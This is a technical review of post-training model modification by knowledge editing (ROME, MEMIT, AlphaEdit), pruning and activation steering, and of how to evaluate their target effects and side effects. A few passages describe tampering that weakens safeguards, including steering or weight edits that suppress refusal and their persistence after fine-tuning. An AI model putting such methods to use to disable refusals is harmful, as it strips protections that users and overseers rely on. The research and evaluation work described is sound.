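# Modifying Language Models by Weight Editing, Pruning and Activation Steering: What Changes and How to Test It

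## What can be changed in a language model after training

Weight editing, pruning and activation steering can change how a language model behaves after training, without ordinary retraining. Weight editing changes the values of a small part of the model's weights, usually to replace one stored fact with another. Pruning removes parts of the model, mostly to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations while it generates text, normally without altering the stored model. Developers use these techniques to maintain models, and researchers use them in experiments on how models work. The techniques can also weaken a model's safeguards, deliberately or accidentally, so anyone who receives a modified model needs to find out what the modification did.

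### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". A program then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer takes hundreds of steps.

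The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine the probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text. Changing a weight affects every later text the model processes with it, while a changed activation lasts for a single run.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this design in terms of a residual stream: one running vector (a list of numbers) per token, to which every layer adds its result. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something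 from "France". Its MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately, and often supplies factual knowledge, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. If *h* is the vector that enters a layer, and one ignores a rescaling step, the layer computes

*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

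GPT-3 has 96 such layers. After the last one, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Because the stream is a running sum, whatever enters it at one layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A small intervention can therefore affect the output, as well as other computations in unintended ways.

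Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as a request for help in building a weapon. Refusal depends on the same weights as everything else the model does, so a developer who publishes those weights releases refusal together with the model's other abilities.

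An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this unrestricted access with closed models, which users can at most fine-tune through a service the provider controls. It defines tampering as changes to weights or activations that can undermine safeguards, even unintentionally. It also points out that evaluators often test safety only on the original model, and so overestimate how well its safeguards will hold.

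### Directions, projections and rank

A common way to find a direction in activation space is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation over one set of texts from the average over another. The vectors in a large model's residual stream have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the activations at some layer average (4, 5) over formal letters and (1, 1) over casual messages. Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives (3, 4), a vector that points from casual to formal. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, *d* = (0.6, 0.8).

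Suppose a new text has activation (5, 5). Its score along *d*, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The formal letters average 6.4 and the casual messages 1.4, so the new text looks formal. The part of the activation that lies along *d*, called its projection onto *d*, is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). An engineer can remove the direction by subtracting this projection, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a score of zero. An engineer can also strengthen the direction. Adding 2*d* changes (5, 5) to (6.2, 6.6) and raises the score from 7 to 9.

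Whether concepts correspond to directions is an empirical question. Barez and colleagues treat this claim, called the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, mention an exception, the days of the week, which some models represent as a circle. Models may also have more concepts than perpendicular directions to store them in. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, which is 12,288 for GPT-3's residual stream. If models store more concepts than that, as many researchers suspect, some directions must overlap, and pushing an activation along one also pushes it slightly along others. In the example, adding 2*d* to make a text more formal also moves the activation 1.2 units along (1, 0), whatever later layers use that direction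 for.

A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and any change to its weights amounts to adding a second matrix to it. The rank of the added matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move the output. For example, an added matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 0) into (2, 1) and the input (0, 1) into (4, 2), which is twice as long in the same direction. It can move the output only along that line, so its rank is one. It turns the input (2, −1) into (0, 0), so the change has no effect on that input. A matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) can move the output in two independent directions, so its rank is two.

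A rank-one change responds to a single direction in the input and changes the output along a single direction. For a square matrix 12,288 entries wide, specifying an arbitrary change takes about 151 million numbers, while a rank-one change takes only 24,576. A low-rank change can still have a large effect, because multiplying it by a thousand does not alter its rank.

### Fine-tuning as the standard of comparison

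The usual way to change a finished language model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. The engineer supplies prompts with the desired responses. Using a method called gradient descent, a program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the probability of those responses, adjusts the weights slightly to raise it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common variant, the program instead raises a score from a second model that has been trained on people's preferences. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) judge that full fine-tuning usually brings reliable gains on the intended task, but that it needs a lot of data and computing power and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before.

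Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains fewer weights. The engineer freezes an original matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx* for an input *x*. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. A rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3. With rank four, applied to two kinds of attention matrix, an engineer had to save only a 35-megabyte file, called an adapter, for each new version of GPT-3, instead of 350 gigabytes. The adapter's owner can keep it separate or merge it by adding *BA* into *W*. The owner can later recover *W* by subtracting *BA*, but someone who receives only the merged model cannot do this.

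How closely a LoRA adapter matches full fine-tuning depends on what one measures. Hugging Face's practitioner guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports a finding by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), which builds on their work, describes the difference in terms of intruder dimensions, which are dominant directions in the tuned matrix that resemble none in the original. Full fine-tuning does not produce them. Intervening on these dimensions restores the model's earlier behaviour, which is good evidence that they cause forgetting.

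The target effect of a modification is the change it was meant to produce, and a side effect is any other change in behaviour it causes, welcome or not. Two modifications can do equally well at the task they were made for and still have different side effects.

### Editing, pruning and steering

Knowledge editing changes one or more facts stored in a model by altering a few of its weight matrices. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Olaf Scholz" and should now answer "Friedrich Merz". The engineer specifies a subject, a relation and a new object, and an algorithm computes what to add to a matrix, usually in an MLP layer. In ROME, a much-studied method, the addition has rank one. Its input direction corresponds to the subject, and its output direction makes the new answer likely.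 The edit is meant to change the model's answer about the chancellor without affecting other facts, such as the capital of Germany.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole units, such as neurons, attention heads or entire layers. The simplest method zeroes the weights already closest to zero and needs no data. Other methods run sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter least. The target effect is usually a smaller or faster model that behaves exactly as before, so almost any change in its answers is a side effect. Setting weights to zero saves memory or time only if the storage format and hardware can take advantage of the zeros, whereas removing a layer saves both on any machine.

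Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. The engineer replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v* at one or more layers, where *v* is the vector and α sets the strength. The vector often comes from difference-in-means, as with the formal letters above, and researchers have found usable directions for properties including writing style, truthfulness and refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only or complete way the model represents it.

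Weight changes and activation changes overlap. Adding a matrix *M* to a layer's weights shifts the layer's output for an input *x* by *Mx*, so every weight change is also an activation shift that varies with the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between the two that holds for small changes and may fail for large ones. Glass and colleagues show that an engineer can write some forms of steering permanently into the weights. This works for removing or amplifying a projection, but not for adding the same fixed vector every time, because a weight matrix only rescales and recombines its input. A model labelled "steered" may therefore have either the original weights or modified ones.

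| Method | What it alters | Does the change persist in the saved model? | Data it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All weights, or a low-rank addition to some of them | Yes; an unmerged adapter is a separate file | Example responses or preference scores, often in large numbers | Full fine-tuning: return to a saved original. Adapter: detach or subtract it |
| Knowledge editing | A few weight matrices, usually in MLP layers | Yes | Little more than the fact and its replacement | Restore the original matrices; without them, partial repair |
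| Pruning | Individual weights, or whole units and layers | Yes | None, or a sample of text | Return to a saved original |
| Activation steering | Activations during a run | No, unless an engineer writes it into the weights | Often a modest set of contrasting prompts | Stop adding the vector; if it is in the weights, restore them |

The entries describe typical cases. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning, adapters, prompting and steering, but not editing or pruning, and they call their own ratings indicative.

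An edit can be partly undone without the original weights, but how well this works varies by model. Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest components of the edited matrix without knowing anything about the edit. At best, this restored the original next token in about 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that reverses chosen edits while largely preserving the others, at least when the model contains a moderate number of edits.

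Comparing weight files to see whether an edit is still present is also a poor way to tell whether it still affects the model's behaviour. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models to suppress refusal, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data, of which roughly 0.1% consisted of refusals. The suppression lost 69% of its effect on average. Yet across all their experiments, fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the steering edits had removed from the weights.

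### What an evaluation has to establish

The evaluator therefore has to test the model's behaviour, and has four questions to answer. The first is whether the target effect occurred. To answer it, the evaluator has to compare the modified model with the unmodified one, using the same prompts and text-generation settings. If a model outputs "Friedrich Merz" after an edit, that is little evidence that the edit worked if it gave the same answer before.

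A modification may not work on new inputs. For example, an edit that works for "The chancellor of Germany is" may fail for "Who leads the German government?", and Barez and colleagues note that a steering direction from one set of texts may not carry over to another. The evaluator therefore needs to test the modification on prompts that the engineer did not use to build or tune it.

Side effects are common enough to expect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models and scored their responses for 67 behaviours. In 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, steering one behaviour had a significant effect on the other, which amounts to roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Standard benchmarks would miss many such changes because each covers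 only what its designers chose to measure. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model read paired free-form responses from the original and modified models and propose differences.

An apparent difference may be an artefact, because models produce varied text from the same prompt and the judge, a model or classifier that labels the responses, makes mistakes. Pope and colleagues test each proposed difference on prompts that were not used to suggest it, with a judge that does not know which model wrote which response. Ong and colleagues added random vectors in place of meaningful ones, which moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbance alone does not explain their results. Running many tests can also produce false positives. For one model, Ong and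 colleagues tested 52 steering directions against 66 other behaviours each, or 3,432 pairs. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would flag about 170 of these even if steering had no side effects, so they applied a statistical correction for the number of tests.

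## Editing facts in the weights and testing the edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later fact-editing methods build on. ROME began as a way to test a theory about where models store facts, and its formula follows from that theory.

### How an MLP layer could store a fact

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list of numbers. The second, *W*, turns that list into the vector the layer adds to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key *k* and the result *Wk* as a value *v*. In this interpretation, when the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at "Needle" identifies the landmark, and the value carries what the model has memorised about it, including that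 it is in Seattle. The same matrix produces the values for all keys, so changing the value for one key usually shifts the values for others.

To find the layers that matter, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, they leave the input unchanged and record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

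"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. The paper concludes that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model reads the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

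### The rank-one update

Before changing any weights, ROME computes a key for the subject and a value for the new fact. To get the key *k*\*, it runs the subject through the model after about 50 short random openings and averages the keys at the subject's last token. To get the value *v*\*, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the new answer likely when substituted for the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in the model's predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is a". This encourages the model to keep treating the subject as the same kind of thing.

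The program then has to alter *W* so that it turns *k*\* into *v*\* exactly, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. If the columns of *K* are the other keys and the columns of *V* their values, the problem is to

minimise ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖² subject to *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*.

The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The derivation assumes that *W* already fits the old pairs as well as possible, so *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. Adding the constraint *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* with a Lagrange multiplier *Λ* changes this to *ŴC* = *VK*ᵀ + *Λk*\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = *Λk*\*ᵀ, and multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives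 the update. The constraint then determines *Λ*.

A two-by-two example shows how the formula works. Let *W* have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let *C* have rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so that text uses the first key direction more heavily than the second. The subject's key *k*\* is (1, 1), and its new value should be (2, 6). *W* currently maps the key to (2, 1), so the update must add (0, 5) to the output. *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with *k*\* is 1.25, so *Λ* = (0, 5) / 1.25 = (0, 4). The update therefore has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4), and the new matrix has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), which maps (1, 1) to (2, 6).

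The edit also changes the values for other keys. The value for (1, 0), in the heavily used direction, moves by 1, from (2, 0) to (2, 1), while the value for (0, 1) moves by 4. An update that ignored *C* would have moved both by 2.5. Using *C* therefore shifts more of the change to directions that are rarely used, at least in the text from which the engineer estimated *C*.

Because the update has rank one, it shifts every row of the matrix by a multiple of the same vector. Youssef and colleagues show how an investigator can use this pattern to identify the edited layer.

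### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng and several of the same colleagues followed it in 2022 with MEMIT, which inserts many together. Let *K*₁ hold the keys of the new facts, *E* the changes their values need, and *K*₀ a sample of keys to preserve. MEMIT looks for the update *Δ* that minimises

‖*ΔK*₁ − *E*‖² + ‖*ΔK*₀‖²,

which is *Δ* = *EK*₁ᵀ(*K*₁*K*₁ᵀ + *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹. The new facts are now one side of a compromise and no longer an exact requirement. In the example above, this formula raises the second entry of the subject's value from 1 to about 3.8, well short of 6. Giving less weight to the preserved keys would bring it closer.

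MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, so no single matrix has to change as much as it would under ROME. With five layers, the edit to the first is meant to supply a fifth of the missing change. MEMIT then recomputes what is still missing and edits the second layer to supply a quarter of that, and so on until the last layer, which is edited to supply the rest.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the compromise with a projection. It finds the directions that the preserved keys use most and removes them from the update. Suppose that every preserved key in the example lies along (1, 0). The update can then act only on the second direction. If we ignore AlphaEdit's other penalties, it adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 5). The subject's key gets its new value, (2, 6), and the value for (1, 0) does not change.

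In a real model, the preserved keys use almost every direction a little, so AlphaEdit needs a threshold above which a direction counts as occupied. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the default threshold protects only a few dozen of the thousands of directions in Llama-3-8B. A stricter threshold protected unrelated facts better but made more of the edits fail. AlphaEdit seems to work mostly because it keeps its updates small. Switching the projection off barely changed the results, whereas weakening a separate penalty on the size of the update made editing collapse. *FisherEdit* proposes a rival method, but one of its control experiments supports this explanation. After 1,000 edits, a plain penalty on size without any projection averaged 87.71 points over three editing tests, against 87.73 for AlphaEdit.

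### Four tests of one edit

Researchers often test editing methods with false facts, because a model is unlikely to produce them before the edit. One of Meng and colleagues' examples is "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (Curie was a physicist). The table shows how the four standard tests apply to this edit.

| Test | What it measures | Example prompt | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
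| Reliability | Whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit | "Pierre Curie's area of work is" | Medicine |
| Generality | Whether the new answer holds when the wording changes | "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" | A description of medical work |
| Locality | Whether other facts stay as they were | "Robert A. Millikan's area of work is" | The same answer as before the edit |
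| Portability | Whether facts that follow from the edited one change with it | "Marie Curie's husband worked in the field of" | Medicine |

After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL continued the second prompt by crediting Curie with the first vaccine. It still gave Millikan's field as astronomy. That answer is wrong, since Millikan, like Curie, was a physicist, but an edit to Curie should not change it. After an edit with MEND, which trains a second network to propose weight changes, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. With a restricted form of fine-tuning, by contrast, the edit did not carry over to new wording, and the model still described Curie as the discoverer of radium.

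Portability is harder for ROME because its edits work in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

Over 7,500 such edits, ROME scored 100% for reliability and 96.4% for generality. Its locality score was 75.4%, against 78.1% for the unedited model. The scoring is lenient, however, since an edit passes the reliability test if the model gives "medicine" a higher probability than "physics", even if it would write something else. Fifteen volunteers who compared generated texts also found ROME's output somewhat less fluent than that of the restricted fine-tuning, which the automatic scores had missed.

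### Scoring that gives away part of the answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated editing under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a benchmark, QAEdit, from three sets of ordinary questions and edited models to correct their own mistakes. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with the roughly 96% reported in earlier evaluations. Success rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which keeps edits in an external lookup store, to 61.1% for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning. ROME reached 58.5%.

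Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once over the whole text, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. For example, one QAEdit question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the target is "Horacio Coppola". The model is given "Horacio" when it predicts "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong. For this reason, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure.

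Yang, Sun and colleagues also changed the scoring one step at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it and gives success rates as percentages. WISE, like GRACE, stores edits in an added memory.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, output cut to the target's length, share of matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
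| Instructions added to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge decides whether the answer is correct | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE, the largest drop comes at the last step. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Failing to stop and never acquiring the fact both give the user a bad answer, but an evaluator should record them separately because they are different faults.

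### Locality tests that miss the damage

A locality test can only detect damage to the facts it checks. On zsRE, an older benchmark that checks each edit against a randomly chosen fact, Meng and colleagues measured almost the same locality for every method, between 23% and 25%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%. They then built CounterFact, which tests closely related subjects, such as Millikan after an edit to a fact about Curie. CounterFact revealed damage that zsRE's random facts had missed, with locality falling from 78.1% in the unedited model to 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.9% after MEND.

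Testing facts about related subjects is not enough, because these are still short encyclopaedic statements like the edits themselves. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Moir* that edited models can keep this kind of knowledge while losing the ability to do mathematics or write code. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits applied in batches, Qwen3-8B solved only 10.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. A locality test made only of encyclopaedic facts would hardly detect this loss, and it would not reveal the political and ethical drift that one audit found after a ROME edit.

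Kwon and colleagues trace the loss to the matrix *C*. Editors usually estimate it from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code, so the update can disturb the directions that those tasks use. When the researchers estimated *C* from text generated by the model itself, accuracy after the same 20,000 edits was 79.9%. This comparison is with their own proposal, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, whose developers publish its training data. The model scored 48.5% on GSM8K when *C* was estimated from a sample of that data, against 35.2% with Wikipedia, though the edits were modestly less successful. An evaluator should therefore test abilities unrelated to the edited facts, starting with mathematics and code.

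### Collapse after one edit, decline after many

Earlier studies found that a single ROME edit can badly damage a model's general performance when the subject is one token long and opens the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern with three new edits to GPT-2 XL. Teaching the model that Sri Lanka lies to the south of Australia did no general harm, since "Sri Lanka" is more than one token. Changing the capital of Germany to Paris did none either, since "Germany" was in the middle of the prompt. The third edit changed the answer to "China is located on the continent of" to "Antarctica". Its subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold.

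The same failure is visible in the weights. ROME divides by (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*, which was 1.25 in the two-by-two example. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the entries 1 and 4 in the update would become 1,000 and 4,000. In the China edit, both the divisor and the size of the update were about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. Anyone with the original weights can measure the size of the update directly. Without them, measuring the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text would clearly show a collapse of this kind.

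Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in each of three models and scored the results under realistic conditions. They used a corrected version of ROME, because the original code computes its keys inconsistently, but its success rate still fell to 0.1%. MEMIT's fell to 0.2% or less. The average over all methods was 9.3%, and FT-M did best with 40.5%. On average, the edited models answered 21.3% of the locality questions correctly. GRACE preserved all of the locality answers, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

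Later edits partly overwrite earlier ones. When Yang, Sun and colleagues used MEMIT to add 100 facts to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as they added the others. Edits in later batches also succeeded less often. With 1,000 edits, MEMIT did best when it made them all in a single batch, but no combination of method and batch size they tried reached 30%. A claim about an editing method is therefore hard to interpret without the number of edits and how they were batched.

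### MedKIT, FisherEdit and ManiEdit

Three studies from 2026 examine repeated editing and reach very different conclusions about some of the same methods. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of adding knowledge to a model, including editing, fine-tuning and document retrieval. The paper introduced no new method, although one of its authors co-wrote GRACE, which is among the 12. The facts came from cancer trials, for example that one chemotherapy regimen is inferior to another for colon cancer. The researchers asked each model the original question, a reworded version and a version with the two treatments swapped. They also asked for an open-ended comparison and a treatment recommendation that should reflect the new fact.

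Most methods improved answers to the original question, but the gains shrank as the questions differed more from it. GRACE gained 46 percentage points on the original wording and 0.5 when the wording changed. Fine-tuning methods gained an average of 49 points on the original questions, 36 on reworded ones and 19 on swapped ones. None of the 12 methods produced a meaningful gain on open-ended comparisons or recommendations. Models gained 20 to 50 points when the prompt included the evidence, so difficulty alone does not explain the poor results. MEMIT gained 21 points on the original question and AlphaEdit lost 9, and both damaged neighbouring medical facts. On a separate set of general facts from Wikidata, MEMIT did little damage to neighbouring facts, but it again produced no gain on questions that required reasoning from the new fact.

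FisherEdit estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight and penalises changes to the more sensitive weights more heavily. Yang, Fu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and compared it with 12 other editing methods. On CounterFact, its average score across three editing tests was 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's, depending on the model. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.

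*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses passages of free text as edits instead of single facts. It penalises changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily and projects each update away from the keys of earlier edits. After 500 edits, Qwen2.5-7B stayed within about one percentage point of its original accuracy on three language tasks. Accuracy fell almost to zero within 100 edits with two rival methods and within 500 with a third. The editing scores measure how closely the output resembles the target text, so a fluent answer with one wrong detail could still score well.

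| Study | Edits | Main result | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedKIT | 283 clinical facts in 48 weekly batches, five models | Recall improves, but use of the new fact in open-ended answers does not | Benchmark authors without a competing method; one co-wrote GRACE |
| FisherEdit | 1,000 facts in sequence, three models | CounterFact averages of 79.2 to 88.8, against 76.8 to 87.7 for AlphaEdit | The method's own authors |
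| ManiEdit | Up to 500 passages in sequence, two models | General abilities nearly unchanged, while those of three rivals collapse | The method's own authors |

AlphaEdit and GRACE each had opposite results in the FisherEdit and MedKIT experiments. AlphaEdit's reliability was above 99% on CounterFact for all three models in the FisherEdit experiments, but in MedKIT it made models worse on the questions it was supposed to update. GRACE's reliability was 22% on Llama-3-8B in the FisherEdit experiments, but it produced a large gain in MedKIT. The studies used different facts, question formats and settings, so neither result refutes the other. Still, a method's rank in experiments designed to test a competing method is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. The MedKIT finding about reasoning deserves more weight because it held for every method tested and appeared again with general facts.

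### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

ROME's design assumes that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had learned. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and then applied ROME at several layers. If the assumption were right, edits should work best at the layers where tracing found the fact.

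Causal tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits within that range changed them. The relationship was stronger in a modified task that resembled causal tracing, where the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

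However, ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation among facts for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting the same pattern with other editing methods, measures and models.

Meng and colleagues had evidence for the opposite view. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best near the middle layers they had identified by tracing. Both results can be true, because an average over many facts may indicate a useful region of the model without showing where to edit a particular fact. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If they were right, it is less surprising that an edit works away from the traced layer, and there is less reason to trace each fact.

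Later work also casts doubt on layer-by-layer tracing. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings and got a different layer each time (16, 12 and 20). They also edited Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. After the edit, "Germany" became the model's leading candidate at layer 24, whereas signs of the original answer had first appeared at layer 39. The edit changed the answer without reproducing how the model had retrieved the original one. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at a software library's default layer.

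The main counterargument is that a layer is too coarse a unit for locating facts. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) breaks MLP activity into many sparse features, each ideally standing for one concept, and edits only the features that contributed to the old answer. It reports near-perfect editing scores after 1,000 sequential edits, and general abilities that hold up after 3,000 but decline with rival methods. However, SCAN leaves the original weights unchanged and applies an edit only when a prompt activates similar features, so its success may be due as much to this selectivity as to locating the fact.

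There is better evidence that the choice of token matters. ROME generalised poorly when Meng and colleagues took the key from a token other than the last one in the subject. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing distinctive tokens in a passage, instead of cutting it at fixed intervals, improved ManiEdit's similarity scores by 4.6 points on average. The same change improved another editor in all six settings they tried. A causal trace of the fact is still weak evidence that the engineer edited the right layer, so the edit also has to pass the behavioural tests.

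## Pruning a model to make it smaller and testing what was lost

Engineers prune a model to make it cheaper to run, and unlike those who edit a fact, they want all its answers to stay the same. Frantar and Alistarh note in *SparseGPT* (2023) that a model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so it needs at least five 80-gigabyte processors to run. If many of those weights contribute almost nothing, removing them should save money without affecting users. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with perplexity and multiple-choice questions, which miss much of what pruning changes.

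### Single weights, regular patterns or whole layers

Pruning the individual weights that matter least does the least damage, but most software can't use zeros scattered through the matrices to save memory or time. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal zeroed up to 70% of the weights in three models and measured no saving in either. Mistral-7B still occupied 14.5 gigabytes and took about 0.27 seconds per question on Apple hardware.

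Processors can exploit zeros that follow a regular pattern. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four consecutive weights are zero, and some Nvidia chips can skip them. In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger found that LLaMA-3.1-8B processed about 41,500 tokens per second unpruned, 42,300 with half its weights removed without a fixed pattern, and 71,200 with half removed in the 2:4 pattern. But the 2:4 pattern restricts which weights the engineer can remove, so it usually reduces quality more.

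Removing whole layers needs no such hardware support, but it is the bluntest option, because everything those layers did goes with them.

### Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT

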